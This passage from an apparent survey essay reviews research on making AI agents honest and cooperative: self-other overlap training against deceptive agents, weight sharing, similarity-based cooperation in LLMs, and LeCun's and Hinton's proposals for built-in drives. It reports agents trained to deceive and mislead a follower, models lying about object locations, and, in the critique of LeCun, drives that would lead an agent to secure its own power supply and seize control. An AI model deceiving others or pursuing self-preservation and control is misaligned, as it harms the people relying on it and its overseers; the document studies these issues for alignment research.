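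The training had less effect on new stories. On a treasure hunt with Bob, the rate fell from 98% to 58%. In an escape room, where one of two rooms holds the key, it fell only from 100% to 95%. The larger models generalised better. In the later version, both went from about 100% to 0% on a scenario for which nobody had written training prompts. That is encouraging, although in all these stories the model and Bob want the same object and Bob asks where it is.

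The models' explanations are less reassuring than their answers. After training, Mistral correctly sent Bob to the dining room for the espresso machine, but added that the fork in the bedroom was "a decoy to mislead others". In another house it named the right room and explained that a gaming computer would probably be where people use it most, although the prompt had already given the computer's location. These sound more like reasons for a guess about where an object is than reasons for not lying. It is also debatable whether telling a burglar where to find an espresso machine is prosocial.

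### The agent that stopped leading others astray

The same paper includes a reinforcement learning experiment in which the reward and the overlap loss favour opposite behaviours. A blue agent knows which of two landmarks is the goal. A red agent doesn't, so it follows the blue one and gets stuck if it reaches the fake landmark. Carauleanu and colleagues first trained a deceptive blue agent by rewarding it for trapping the red one. It learned to move towards the fake landmark when followed and then turn to the goal. They also trained an honest agent without this incentive.

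They then trained the deceptive blue agent for another 10,000 episodes, keeping its deceptive reward and adding the overlap loss. The "self" pattern came from observations in which the red agent was out of sight, and the "other" pattern came from the same observations edited to put the red agent nearby. To preserve the blue agent's other skills, they added another loss term that penalised changes in its velocity. Afterwards the blue agent mostly went straight to the goal, and its behaviour was closer to the honest agent's than to its own earlier behaviour.

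This is stronger evidence than the burglar test that an auxiliary loss can change behaviour against the reward. But the agent may have learned something quite simple. Its network computes the velocity directly from the last hidden layer. If the activations were identical with and without the red agent nearby, the blue agent would move as if nobody were following it, so it would not make detours to trap a follower.

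Ignoring others happens to be honest in this environment, but elsewhere it could prevent an agent from helping. Yoshida and Man's full-empathy Possessor, for example, could not respond to its Partner's hunger if its activations had to be the same whether or not it saw a hungry Partner.

Carauleanu and colleagues also used overlap to tell their original deceptive and honest agents apart. The honest one had the higher average overlap, and with enough episodes the classification was always right. But they apparently trained only one policy of each kind, so the result shows that overlap can reliably separate those two networks, not whether it would identify deceptive agents in general.

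### The dispute about ordinary fine-tuning

Critics have argued that the burglar result has an ordinary explanation. A model asked to suggest a room to itself would name the one with the espresso machine, but when asked to suggest a room to Bob, it names the other. Training the model to process both requests alike makes it give the obvious answer, the room with the espresso machine, to both. On this view, ordinary fine-tuning on honest answers would have produced the same result more easily.

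Michael Vaiana, one of the paper's authors, replied that overlap training does not specify any output. The training prompts do not say which rooms exist or what is in them, so they have no correct answer. The loss also pulls the two activation patterns towards each other without treating either as the target. The model could have ended up deceiving Bob half the time, or giving itself the wrong room. Vaiana said he would have expected an even mixture, and was surprised that training led to honest answers so consistently across models and runs. If this happens because honest answers are more obvious, he added, that is a useful property to exploit.

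The reply answers the charge that the training data contained the honest answers. It is a little weaker for the workshop version, where the loss compared outputs, but even that loss didn't specify which output the two prompts should share. The reply does not establish that the model became honest because it represented Bob more like itself. Establishing that would take controls, such as fine-tuning on honest answers or matching the activations for two strangers instead of for the model and Bob. Vaiana agreed that a comparison with ordinary fine-tuning would be worthwhile, but said the paper only set out to test whether the method works at all.

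Another objection is that assistants need to tell themselves and their users apart. Someone who asks a robot for a sandwich does not want the robot to get itself one. Vaiana accepts that complete overlap would ruin a model's abilities, and hopes to create overlap only where it prevents dangerous deception. The designers would still have to find those places. Kuhn, Pang and Chauhan (2026) make a related criticism in *Artificial Empathy*, calling the method "primarily intuition-driven" and noting that it relies on correctly identifying which activations represent the self and which represent others.

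Kuhn and colleagues instead want an agent to use its own workings to recognise and predict other agents. In a small grid world, their system started from the weights of an agent trained to collect food. It learned to imitate a different agent that was heading for an edge, even with a randomly moving decoy present. So far the system only predicts, and combining the other agent's goals with its own remains future work. Albarracin and colleagues also model a partner with a copy of the agent's own structure, but they treat this as perspective-taking and use the separate weight λ for concern. The overlap loss has no such weight, so any concern for others would have to come from the similarity itself.

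### A controlled test on another task

No independent group appears to have repeated the burglar experiment. In *VALCON*, the nearest follow-up, Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) apply an overlap loss to a different problem. They found that language models often write an example for a given principle, such as an answer meant to violate it, and then label the example differently when they judge it afresh. Their loss treats the model's internal state on text it wrote as "self" and its state on matching text it did not write as "other".

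Unlike Carauleanu and colleagues, they included fine-tuning controls. They trained one control on the same labelled examples without the overlap loss. They trained another the same way but gave extra weight to violations, as in the overlap version. The table shows how often each model recognised violations in difficult cases.

| Model | No fine-tuning | Ordinary fine-tuning | With extra weight on violations | With the overlap loss as well |
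|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion parameters | 36.6% | 40.9% | 26.5% | 45.9% |
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion | 55.2% | 44.5% | 62.5% | 62.8% |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 70.1% | 69.6% | 69.9% | 73.2% |

The last two columns give the fairest comparison. The overlap loss added 19 points for the smallest model, almost nothing for the next, and 3 points for the largest. The 19-point gain is partly due to a poor control, which did worse than the model without fine-tuning. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, the smallest model gained 5 points.

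Greater similarity did not reliably go with better judgement either. In the 1.7-billion-parameter model, ordinary fine-tuning reduced the distance between the two internal states by 33%, compared with 37% with the overlap loss, but accuracy was 18 points lower. Wu and colleagues conclude that the distance alone does not explain the gains. Their experiment provides little evidence about deception, but it suggests that adding an overlap loss can sometimes improve on ordinary fine-tuning, and that its designers may be wrong about why it helps.

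### Why the overlap loss has no reward of its own

Vaiana also remarked that it is easy to train a toy model that has an overlap loss close to zero but still distinguishes itself from others. The blue agent's network shows how this is possible. Its hidden units are leaky ReLUs, whose output halves when their input is halved. Halving all the weights and biases leading into the first hidden layer, and the biases of the second, therefore halves every activation in both layers. Doubling the weights from the second layer to the output then restores the original velocity exactly.

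The agent moves as it did before, but the differences between its activation patterns have halved, so their average square has fallen by three quarters. The penalty on changes in velocity is zero because the velocity has not changed. Repeating the procedure brings the overlap loss arbitrarily close to zero, yet the agent still traps the red agent. A low loss therefore did not require honesty, and training happened to lower it in a way that changed the agent's behaviour.

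For the same reason, no reward function could replace the overlap loss during learning. The original network and the rescaled one choose the same velocity for every observation, so they have the same expected return under any reward function, but their overlap losses differ. The status-quo loss would be the same for two such networks, because it depends on the probabilities of their actions and the resulting rewards.

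A designer could still look for a reward that reproduces the trained model's behaviour, since for any change in a policy there is some reward that reproduces it. But many rewards would fit equally well. In the burglar scenario, a model might give the same answers if training had rewarded it for honesty, for Bob's success, or for naming the room with the most valuable object. These rewards would lead to different answers if Bob asked where the fork was, or if a lie would help him more than the truth.

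## Inductive biases under an unchanged reward: shared weights, self-prediction and memory

The overlap loss trains a network to process itself and another agent similarly. A designer can also use a single network to control both agents. Each agent's reward still counts only its own payoff, but its partner behaves exactly as it would in the same position. Whether the two agents cooperate depends on how the designer computes the gradient.

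### One network for both agents

Researchers often train groups of similar agents with shared weights so that one network learns from every agent's experience. Each agent still acts on its own observations, so two agents in different places can behave differently. The usual method treats each agent's experience as a separate sequence of observations, actions and rewards, and updates the network on all of them.

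In *Calibration of Shared Equilibria in General Sum Partially Observable Markov Games*, Vadori, Ganesh and colleagues (2020) showed that this update has, on average, the same effect as picking one agent at random and improving its policy for its own reward while all the other agents keep the current policy.

In the running prisoner's dilemma, a single number p now sets both agents' probability of cooperating. Agent 1's expected payoff is −2 − p₁ + 2p₂, so its gradient with p₂ held fixed is −1. Agent 2's is also −1. The shared update adds the two together, and p falls until both agents always defect. Sharing weights guarantees that the agents behave alike, but the update ignores this. (Bertrand and colleagues' players also shared one Q-table and did learn to cooperate, but they played a repeated game, which already has a cooperative equilibrium.)

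A designer could instead put p in place of both probabilities before taking the gradient. Agent 1's payoff becomes

−2 − p + 2p = −2 + p,

and the gradient is +1, so both agents learn to cooperate. This calculation and the comparisons with a team reward below are not in Vadori and colleagues' paper, but they need only the payoffs and the policy gradient.

A team reward, which pays each agent the sum of both rewards, also gives a gradient of +1. The policy gradient explains why the two methods agree. When a designer differentiates agent 1's return through both copies of the network, the update follows the average of

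r₁ × [∇ log π(a₁) + ∇ log π(a₂)].

The second term reinforces agent 2's action with agent 1's reward. Adding the same expression for agent 2's return leaves each action multiplied by r₁ + r₂, the team reward. Ordinary weight sharing includes only the terms that pair an agent's action with its own reward.

The stag hunt from earlier gives the same result. With ordinary sharing, the agents learn to hunt together if p starts above 3/4, the same threshold as for selfish agents. Differentiating through both copies lowers the threshold to 3/8, which is also the threshold under Peysakhovich and Lerer's social preference when an agent weights both rewards equally.

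### When the agents' payoffs differ

In these games, agent 1's return through both copies is always half the team's total, because the agents have the same payoffs. More generally, suppose cooperating costs an agent 1 and the agents gain different amounts from each other's cooperation:

J₁ = −p₁ + b₁p₂

J₂ = −p₂ + b₂p₁

The running example has b₁ = b₂ = 2, apart from a constant. With shared weights, the sum of the two returns is (b₁ + b₂ − 2)p, which is the team objective whatever b₁ and b₂ are. Agent 1's return alone is (b₁ − 1)p, which equals half the team objective only if b₁ = b₂.

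The difference can reverse what the agents learn. Let b₁ = 0.5 and b₂ = 2:

| Return that training raises, through both copies | Formula | What both agents learn |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1's | −0.5p | To defect |
| Agent 2's | p | To cooperate |
| The sum | 0.5p | To cooperate |

This game is no longer a prisoner's dilemma, because agent 1 prefers mutual defection, which gives it 0, to mutual cooperation, which gives it −0.5. If b₁ and b₂ are both above 1, all three objectives favour cooperation, but their gradients still differ in size. With b₁ = 1.5 and b₂ = 3, the gradient of agent 1's return is 0.5, while the gradient of half the team objective is 1.25.

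The difference is larger if the network can tell which agent it is controlling, as when Vadori and colleagues include each agent's type in its input. The network can then choose p₁ and p₂ separately. Training it on agent 1's return through both copies would teach it to defect as agent 1 and cooperate as agent 2, at agent 2's expense. Training it on the sum of the returns would still maximise the team's total. The team reward therefore comes from summing the returns, and agent 1's return can replace that sum only when the agents' positions are interchangeable.

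### Expecting a similar agent to choose alike

An agent can also arrive at −2 + p by reasoning about its partner. Douglas Hofstadter's *Metamagical Themas* (1985) describes "superrational" players, who want only their own payoff but assume that any other superrational player facing the same problem will reach the same answer. Such a player compares −1 for mutual cooperation with −2 for mutual defection, and cooperates.

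The agent never considers its partner's payoff in this calculation. In the unequal game above, if each agent assumed that the other would make the same choice as itself, agent 1 would defect and agent 2 would cooperate. Their assumption would then be false, which is why Hofstadter's argument requires both players to face the same problem.

Most agents are similar without being identical. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, extend the idea to such cases. When an agent considers changing its strategy, it assumes that the other agent will make the same change with some probability, here m, and otherwise keep its old strategy. If both agents are defecting in the running prisoner's dilemma, switching to cooperation changes an agent's expected payoff by

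−1 + 2m.

Switching is therefore worthwhile when m is above one half, and Kundu and colleagues find that full cooperation is then the only equilibrium of this kind. Their definition gives ordinary Nash equilibria at m = 0 and requires agents to play the shared strategy with the highest total payoff at m = 1.

An agent that gives weight w to its partner's payoff has a gradient of −1 + 2w, so m and w have the same effect in this game. But for the agent with a social preference, the 2 is what the partner gains from the agent's cooperation, while for the agent that expects to be matched, it is what the agent gains from the partner's cooperation. These gains differ for agent 1 in the unequal game, where its gradients are −1 + 2w and −1 + 0.5m, so it cooperates with w = 1 and defects with m = 1.

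### The causal objection

According to causal decision theory, an agent should judge an action by its effects. In a one-shot game, neither player's choice affects the other's. Whatever an agent's twin does, defecting yields 1 more than cooperating. A causal decision theorist accepts that the twins will probably choose alike, but denies that this gives either of them a reason to cooperate.

An agent following evidential decision theory instead chooses the action with the best expected outcome, treating its own choice as evidence about the world. If the agent has a twin and cooperates, the twin probably cooperates too, which counts in favor of cooperating. Kundu and colleagues acknowledge that their equilibrium requires some reasoning of this kind. They offer the equilibrium mainly as a description of how AI agents behave and do not try to settle which decision theory is right.

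Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, avoid the dispute by analysing the people who design the agents. Two designers each submit a policy. Before acting, each policy receives a single noisy number that measures how different the two policies are. Changing one policy changes the number the other receives, so a designer's choice causally affects the other agent.

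In the simplest example, each agent cooperates if the number is at or below its threshold. The number is the distance between the two agents' thresholds plus random noise between 0 and 1. If both designers choose a threshold of 1, both agents always cooperate. If one designer lowers its threshold to 0.9, its own agent cooperates 80% of the time and the other agent 90%. In the prisoner's dilemma used so far, where each act of cooperation gives the other side 2, the designer gains 0.2 because its own agent cooperates less and loses 0.2 because the other agent does too, so it is no better off. If each act of cooperation gave the other side 3, the designer would still gain 0.2 but lose 0.3, leaving it worse off.

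Mutual cooperation is therefore an ordinary Nash equilibrium between the designers. The reward is unchanged, but policies can now respond to one another, which changes the game. Defection also remains an equilibrium. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that, with a suitable measure of difference, an equilibrium can produce any outcome that gives each player at least what it could secure against a hostile opponent. This includes lopsided outcomes, such as one in which one agent always cooperates and the other cooperates only two thirds of the time. They also proved that under several conditions, including that no policy looks more similar to a given policy than an exact copy, the best equilibrium in games like the prisoner's dilemma gives both players the same reward.

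Finding these equilibria by training is harder. Oesterheld and colleagues built a prisoner's dilemma in which cooperating and defecting are complicated functions that a neural network has to learn. The payoff is −1 for full mutual cooperation and −5 for full mutual defection. When two networks with random starting weights took turns improving against each other, all 26 runs ended at or near mutual defection, with an average payoff of −5.26. After pretraining, 26 of 28 runs reached partial cooperation, and the average payoff over all 28 was about −2.77.

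The pretraining trained a network to increase the sum of its payoffs against an exact copy of itself and against a randomly generated opponent. In a symmetric game, the payoff against a copy is half the pair's total, so the pretraining contains the same hidden team reward as differentiating through both copies. The networks became less cooperative when each then trained for its own payoff against the other. The remaining cooperation lasted without the team reward, but the networks had not learned it without that reward.

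### Agents that predict themselves

Kundu and colleagues give an agent its similarity to others as a number. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that would work out this similarity itself. An ordinary model-based agent predicts how its environment will respond to its actions. The paper's "embedded" agent also predicts its own actions. It assigns probabilities to complete universes, each specifying the agent's behavior as well as everything around it.

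An agent of this kind can learn about its partner from its own choice. Suppose it gives probability one half to each of two universes, one in which both agents cooperate and one in which both defect. If it treats its own action as evidence, cooperating rules out the universe where both defect, and defecting rules out the one where both cooperate. It therefore expects a payoff of −1 from cooperating and −2 from defecting, so it cooperates.

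A causal planner with the same beliefs would ignore the evidence from its own action. It would expect its partner to cooperate with probability one half either way, and so expect −2 from cooperating and −1 from defecting. To cooperate, an agent therefore has to plan evidentially as well as predict itself, and its beliefs about itself have to be linked to its beliefs about others. Meulemans and colleagues show that without such a link, the embedded agent behaves like an ordinary one.

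They choose evidential planning because it allows forms of cooperation that causal planning does not, and because it is closer to how current foundation models work. These models estimate what is likely to follow a given sequence and do not easily represent interventions.

Their main theorem, about agents in repeated games, assumes a "grain of truth", meaning that the universes an agent considers include the real one. This is demanding because the real universe contains other agents that are modelling the agent. Including their policies in the universes it considers can change its own best policy, which the others then have to include in theirs, and so on. If the assumption holds, the agents' predictions become accurate and their behaviour approaches what Meulemans and colleagues call a subjective embedded equilibrium. In this equilibrium, each agent's policy is the best one given its own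 beliefs, including its beliefs about how similar agents behave.

The theorem does not guarantee cooperation, because agents that believe their choices are independent can also satisfy the definition by defecting. Meulemans and colleagues show that one idealised agent meets the grain-of-truth assumption and treats its choices as linked to those of others without being instructed to. It gives higher probability to universes with shorter descriptions, and a universe has a shorter description if its agents resemble one another. Like the superrational player, the agent still has no interest in its partner's reward.

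### How language models respond to similarity

Kundu and colleagues tested whether existing language models reason in this way by asking nine models to play a one-shot prisoner's dilemma with the same incentives as the running example. They instructed each model to maximise its own points and told it how similar its decision-making was to the other player's, from 0% to 100%. They collected ten answers for each setting.

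When the prompt did not mention similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected essentially every time. Six of the nine models went from always defecting at 0% similarity to always cooperating at 100%, completing the switch between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level, and it sometimes followed the causal argument in its written reasoning even at 100%. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often at 80% similarity, in 70% of its answers, but went back to always defecting at the highest levels.

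The models also responded to payoffs roughly as the equilibrium predicts. When Kundu and colleagues gave each player 3 extra points if the other cooperated, the predicted similarity threshold for cooperation fell from 50% to 20%, and Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma began to cooperate at lower similarity.

Because the payoffs in these games are symmetric, a model's choices cannot show whether it cooperates because it expects the other player to do the same or out of concern for that player. The evidence about motive comes from the models' written reasoning, which another language model classified. References to the model's own payoff were common, references to total welfare were rare, and superrational arguments became more frequent as the similarity score rose. Written reasoning does not always reveal why a model gives an answer, but here it is consistent with the models' instructions and with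 their near-universal defection when similarity is not mentioned.

*Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents* (Za, Panos and Čuhel, 2026) reports a compatible result from more than 200,000 decisions by seven models. The models cooperated as much with a stranger whose choices matched their own as with a copy of themselves whose choices matched. *A game theory for foundation models shows new paths to rational cooperation* (Meulemans, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) reports that foundation-model agents that plan optimally also settle into stable cooperation in simple social dilemmas, and attributes this to agents inferring that their partners are similar.

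The inference can go wrong. In another test, Kundu and colleagues told the models that the similarity score came from comparing random die rolls or coin tosses. Gemini and Claude still cooperated more at high scores. DeepSeek and Gemma mostly recognised the scores as noise, though they still cooperated in some answers when the score was 100%. A model that cooperates because of a meaningless number misjudges its partner, and a selfish partner could exploit that mistake.

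### Memory and a mixed pool of partners

In a repeated game, agents can learn about their partners from how those partners act. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) found in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* that ordinary reinforcement learning can produce cooperation in such games if the agents have memory and meet enough different partners.

They used a 100-round prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs from the running example, each increased by 2. Each learning agent had a GRU, a memory component similar to an LSTM, and could use the whole history of the game. It played half its games against another learning agent and half against a simple strategy defined by five random probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. The learner was not told which kind of partner it had.

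Weis and colleagues trained agents with A2C, a standard policy gradient method with a critic, and with their own method, Predictive Policy Improvement, a practical approximation of the embedded agent. Predictive Policy Improvement trains a network to predict observations, rewards and the agent's own actions, uses it to simulate the next 15 rounds, and makes the actions with better simulated results more likely. The agents learned to cooperate with one another under both algorithms, across ten random seeds. Since A2C has no model of itself, self-prediction was not necessary for cooperation.

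Two changes brought defection back. In the first, Weis and colleagues told each learner who its partner was, by giving it the simple strategy's five probabilities or a signal that the partner was another learner. In the second, they removed the simple strategies, so learners met only each other. For the predictive agents, the second change also replaced their pretraining games with random sequences of actions, so the effect of removing the simple strategies is harder to isolate than for A2C.

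### From adaptation to cooperation

To explain these results, Weis and colleagues trained agents in stages, starting with predictive agents that met only the simple strategies. These agents learned to work out a partner's strategy during a game and switch to the best response. Their weights stayed fixed while they played, so they adapted entirely through memory, a process called in-context learning.

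An agent that adapts so readily can be extorted. An extortionate player cooperates just often enough that its partner does better by cooperating, but defects often enough to score higher than its partner. When Weis and colleagues froze an adaptive agent and trained a new one against it, the new agent learned to do this. It earned about 0.9 per round with their predictive method and 1.25 with A2C, compared with 1 for mutual cooperation.

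They then trained two extortionate agents against each other. Each made cooperation more profitable for the other, and because both could still adapt during a game, both cooperated more as the game went on. Weight updates then reinforced the change, and the pair moved towards full cooperation. With A2C, the agents also became more cooperative at first, but over five seeds some pairs later returned to defection.

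In the mixed pool, the simple strategies keep the learners adaptive, which makes them worth extorting, and pressure from both sides leads to cooperation. This also explains the two comparisons. A learner that can identify other learners can defect against them and adapt only to the simple strategies, while one that never meets a simple strategy has little reason to become adaptive.

The reward stays the same and counts only the agent's own payoff. Weis and colleagues changed the training partners and relied on agents' ability to remember and use the history of play. The repeated game has cooperative equilibria if it goes on indefinitely, so the mixed pool of partners mainly affects which equilibrium the learners reach.

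The game lasts a fixed 100 rounds, and two fully rational players who knew this would reason backward from the last round and defect in every one. Weis and colleagues argue that for networks this small, 100 rounds approximate an endless game well enough. Not knowing the partner also changes the game, since a learner has to choose its opening moves for both kinds of partner at once.

The agents cooperated with other learners but were not generous in general. Partway through training, they already often defected against simple strategies that did not behave like tit-for-tat.

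### Larger networks, more or less cooperation

In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) varied the size of Q-learning agents' neural networks in two games. Their standard network had two hidden layers of 32 units each, which is small by current standards.

In Gathering, two agents collect apples for 1 point each. An agent can also fire a beam at its rival, and two hits remove the rival for a while. Firing earns no points, but removing the rival leaves more apples for the agent that fired. In Wolfpack, two wolves chase a prey, and a capture earns a higher reward if both wolves are nearby. Leibo and colleagues counted firing the beam in Gathering and hunting alone in Wolfpack as defection.

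Agents with larger networks defected more in Gathering and less in Wolfpack. Leibo and colleagues attribute this to larger networks making the harder behaviour easier to learn, which is defection in Gathering and cooperation in Wolfpack. In Gathering, an agent can collect apples while mostly ignoring its rival, but has to track the rival to hit it. In Wolfpack, a wolf can hunt alone while ignoring its partner, but hunting together takes coordination.

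The explanation fits both results, although Leibo and colleagues did not vary the difficulty of each behaviour separately. Only network size produced this contrast between the games. In both games, agents that gave more weight to future rewards defected more, and agents that learned from a larger store of past experience defected less.

Network size is a clear case of an inductive bias without any hidden social reward. An agent with a small network may leave its rival alone simply because it has not learned to aim. The agent would then have failed to find its best response, so network size would not be selecting between equilibria, and the peaceful behaviour might disappear with a larger network or more training.

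### Which designs hide a team reward

A partner that always cooperates in the prisoner's dilemma helps to separate these designs, because defecting against it costs the agent nothing.

| Design | What the agent's training or planning raises | Response to a partner that always cooperates |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary weight sharing | Each agent's own return, with the other held fixed | Defects |
| Shared weights, with the sum of returns differentiated through both copies | The team's total return | Cooperates |
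| Superrational or embedded agent | Its own return, assuming that similar agents choose alike | Defects if it recognises that the partner's choice does not depend on its own |
| Memory and a mixed pool of partners | Its own return | Mostly defects |

Only the gradient through both copies contains a team reward. This gradient is reward-equivalent in the strong sense, because giving each agent the sum of both rewards under ordinary weight sharing would produce the same average updates. When the agents' positions are interchangeable, using agent 1's return alone has the same effect.

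The mixed pool selects among equilibria that the repeated game already has, subject to the reservation about the game's fixed length. Similarity fits neither description perfectly. In Oesterheld and colleagues' version, the similarity signal adds cooperative equilibria to the game, while Hofstadter's players and the embedded agents use a different rule for choosing actions. In a symmetric game, a team reward could make agents treat exact copies as these players and agents do, but it would also make them cooperate with strangers.

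Designs that leave out the team reward give an agent no motive to help. In Yoshida and Man's food-sharing task, the Partner has no actions, so a selfish Possessor would have no reason to pass the food even if it had memory, a model of itself or a larger network. It would have a reason if it were trained on the sum of both agents' rewards.

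## Hard-wired drives: LeCun's cost module and Hinton's maternal instincts

A designer can also give an agent a reason to help by building in a drive that later experience can't remove. Yann LeCun, a deep learning pioneer who was then Meta's chief AI scientist, proposed such an agent in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022). Its behaviour comes from "intrinsic objectives" rather than external rewards, and empathy is among the drives he suggests.

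### How the agent chooses an action

LeCun's agent has several modules. Perception estimates the current state of the world, a world model predicts how that state would change under a given series of actions, and an actor proposes the actions. A memory stores past states, and a configurator adjusts the other modules to the task at hand. The cost module gives each state a number, its energy, which LeCun describes as the agent's discomfort, so lower values are better.

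The cost module has two parts. The intrinsic cost is fixed, and LeCun insists that neither learning nor outsiders may change it, to prevent a drift towards bad behaviour. The critic is trainable and predicts what the intrinsic cost will be later on. The total for a state s is

C(s) = Σ uᵢ ICᵢ(s) + Σ vⱼ TCⱼ(s).

Each ICᵢ is a built-in drive, such as hunger or discomfort at a human's pain, and each TCⱼ is part of the critic. The configurator sets the weights u and v.

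When the agent plans, it goes through these steps:

1. Perception estimates the current state, and the cost module computes its cost.
2. The actor proposes a sequence of actions.
3. The world model predicts the states that would follow.
4. The cost module adds up the costs of those states.
5. The actor revises the sequence to lower the total, repeating steps 2 to 5 if necessary.
6. The actor carries out the first action, or the first few, and the agent plans again.
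7. The memory stores the states and their costs, for training the critic later.

LeCun gives no numerical example, so this one uses the food-sharing task. Suppose his agent takes the Possessor's place and has two drives, its own hunger and the Partner's. The world model predicts that eating would leave the agent's hunger at 0 and the Partner's at 3, while passing would leave them at 1 and 0. If both weights are 1 and the critic is neutral, the total cost is 3 for eating and 1 for passing, so the agent passes the food.

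Planning is slow, so the agent also has a policy that acts on what it perceives without using the world model or the cost. The agent trains this policy to imitate the actions that planning selected. LeCun calls acting from the policy Mode-1 and planning Mode-2.

The agent trains the critic by retrieving an earlier state and a later intrinsic cost from memory, then reducing the squared error of the critic's prediction of that cost. LeCun notes that A2C, the algorithm Weis and colleagues used, trains its critic in a similar way.

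### A reward whose formula the agent knows

LeCun contrasts his design with most reinforcement learning, in which the environment supplies the reward "or the cost, which is a negative reward". The environment then acts as the intrinsic cost module, and the agent doesn't know its formula, so it can only act and observe the resulting number. Because LeCun's agent contains the formula, it can calculate how a small change in a predicted state would change the cost, and work back through the world model to find a better plan. He considers this closer to optimal control, in which engineers compute the best actions from a known model and cost, than to reinforcement learning.

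The difference affects how the agent finds good actions, but not which actions are good. If a designer gave an ordinary learner a reward of −IC(s) at every step, with the same weights, the behaviour with the highest total reward would also have the lowest total intrinsic cost. The intrinsic cost is therefore reward-equivalent in the sense that the same behaviour is optimal. The critic would correspond to a value function with the sign reversed. The two agents would learn differently, and LeCun's should need fewer trials in the real world.

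The cost comes from inside the agent, but so does the reward of Keramati and Gutkin's simulated animals. LeCun lists four ways to specify an agent's behaviour: programming it directly, defining an objective, training the agent to copy an expert, and inferring an objective from what an expert does. He prefers defining an objective to programming the behaviour directly, and the intrinsic cost is one such objective.

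### The exchange of August 2025

In August 2025 Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, called for AI with "maternal instincts". Fortune (2025) reported that he wants technology companies to build models that treat people as a mother treats her baby. He argues that the only case he knows of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one is a baby controlling its mother, which evolution made possible by giving mothers the right instincts.

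LeCun replied on LinkedIn that Hinton was proposing a simplified version of LeCun's own idea. According to TechSpot's *Godfathers of AI Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun warn "maternal instincts" are vital* (2025), he wrote that designers should "hardwire the architecture of AI systems" so that the systems can act only to complete objectives people give them, subject to guardrails. The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts* (2025) lists empathy and subservience to humans among these guardrails, along with many simple rules such as not running people over. LeCun compares the guardrails to the instincts and drives of animals.

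In his reply, LeCun proposes including empathy and subservience in a system's objectives and making the system able to act *only* towards its objectives. Only the second idea is architecture in the ordinary sense, because it concerns how the modules connect. The 2022 design does not fully meet that requirement, because in Mode-1 the agent acts without first evaluating the cost of its action.

"Subject to guardrails" may also mean something stricter than LeCun's 2022 weighted sum. Suppose a shortcut saves a delivery robot 10 units of cost but takes it too close to a child, which adds 1 unit of guardrail cost. With a weighted sum, the robot takes the shortcut if the guardrail's weight is below 10. With a strict constraint, the robot discards every plan that breaks the rule, then compares the rest. A reward function can imitate the constraint, at least when outcomes are certain, by using a penalty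 larger than any possible saving. With either method, someone has to define "too close".

LeCun has since become executive chairman of the company Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), a published conversation, he still argues for planning with a world model. He says an intelligent machine needs one component to search for a solution and another to check whether it is good. James Manyika of Google asks how this could work in science, where the objective is often unknown. LeCun proposes curiosity, meaning that a system should try actions whose outcomes it can't predict reliably. This drive to learn would not by itself make a system care about anyone. Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* reports that LeCun expects systems with objectives and built-in guardrails to be safe by construction, much as careful engineering and regulation make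 aircraft safe.

Hinton repeated the point in November, telling a Toronto audience that being intelligent and "wanting what we want" are very different things (Field, 2026, *'Sock puppets'*). Neither he nor LeCun appears to have published a formula for a drive that would make a machine care about people.

### What to write in the fixed module

The most detailed critique of LeCun's design is Steven Byrnes's *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2023). Byrnes classes the design as a form of reinforcement learning with a world model, in which the intrinsic cost serves the same role as innate drives in humans. He argues that nobody knows how to code an intrinsic cost that would produce kindness.

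Some of the drives LeCun names could work against people. If an agent dislikes a low battery and expects that people might not recharge it, it has a reason to secure its own power supply. Pain and curiosity give it similar reasons to take control of its situation. Byrnes argues that removing these drives would not be enough, because curiosity may be necessary for learning and almost any strong goal makes control useful. He also rejects the suggestion that people could solve the problem by treating such machines well. Humans often return kindness because they have other innate motives, and the designer has yet to write those motives into the machine.

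LeCun describes prosocial drives in only a few phrases, such as a low cost when the agent perceives joy in people nearby. Byrnes tries to turn them into a working module. People watch video from the robot's cameras and rate each frame from 1 to 10 for signs that anyone nearby is joyful, in pain, or praising the robot. A network learns to predict a weighted average of the ratings. The designer then freezes its weights and installs the network as part of the intrinsic cost.

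Two networks now have to handle situations unlike any in their training. The frozen one has to recognise joy and pain in them, and the critic has to predict the cost of untried plans. Planning makes errors in either network more serious because it searches for the plan that scores best, and a plan might score well only because the frozen network misreads the resulting scene. In the food example, the intrinsic cost of passing is 2 lower than that of eating. If the critic overestimates the later cost of passing by more than 2, the agent eats, even though its concern for the Partner is intact.

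Byrnes admits he had to guess what LeCun intended, so his version may not be the best one, but it shows that a "hard-wired" module can be a trained network that has stopped learning. He accepts that human kindness makes a solution likely, but warns that kindness might depend on growing up with a human body in a human community. He wants researchers to solve this problem before they finish the rest of the design.

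### Replies to Byrnes

One commenter objected that the intrinsic cost would take the world model's internal representation of a scene as input, not raw video. Byrnes agreed that this might help the frozen network to generalise. But people would then have to label representations they can't readily interpret, and he asked how a module that never changes could use representations that keep changing as the world model learns. Suppose the module adds cost whenever a certain unit in the world model is active, because that unit responds to people in pain. After more training, the unit may respond to something else, which would change the agent's objective even though the module is the same.

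*H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form* (2023) is a longer reply, named after the type of world model LeCun favours. It proposes an extra module called the Altruism Controller, which records how much prosocial and self-serving drives usually contribute to a plan's cost. The normal balance depends on the kind of plan. For example, saving power may dominate when a robot works out how to move its arm, but people's happiness should dominate when it plans its day. If self-serving drives contribute unusually strongly to a plan, the controller either makes the agent reconsider the plan or reconfigures the actor.

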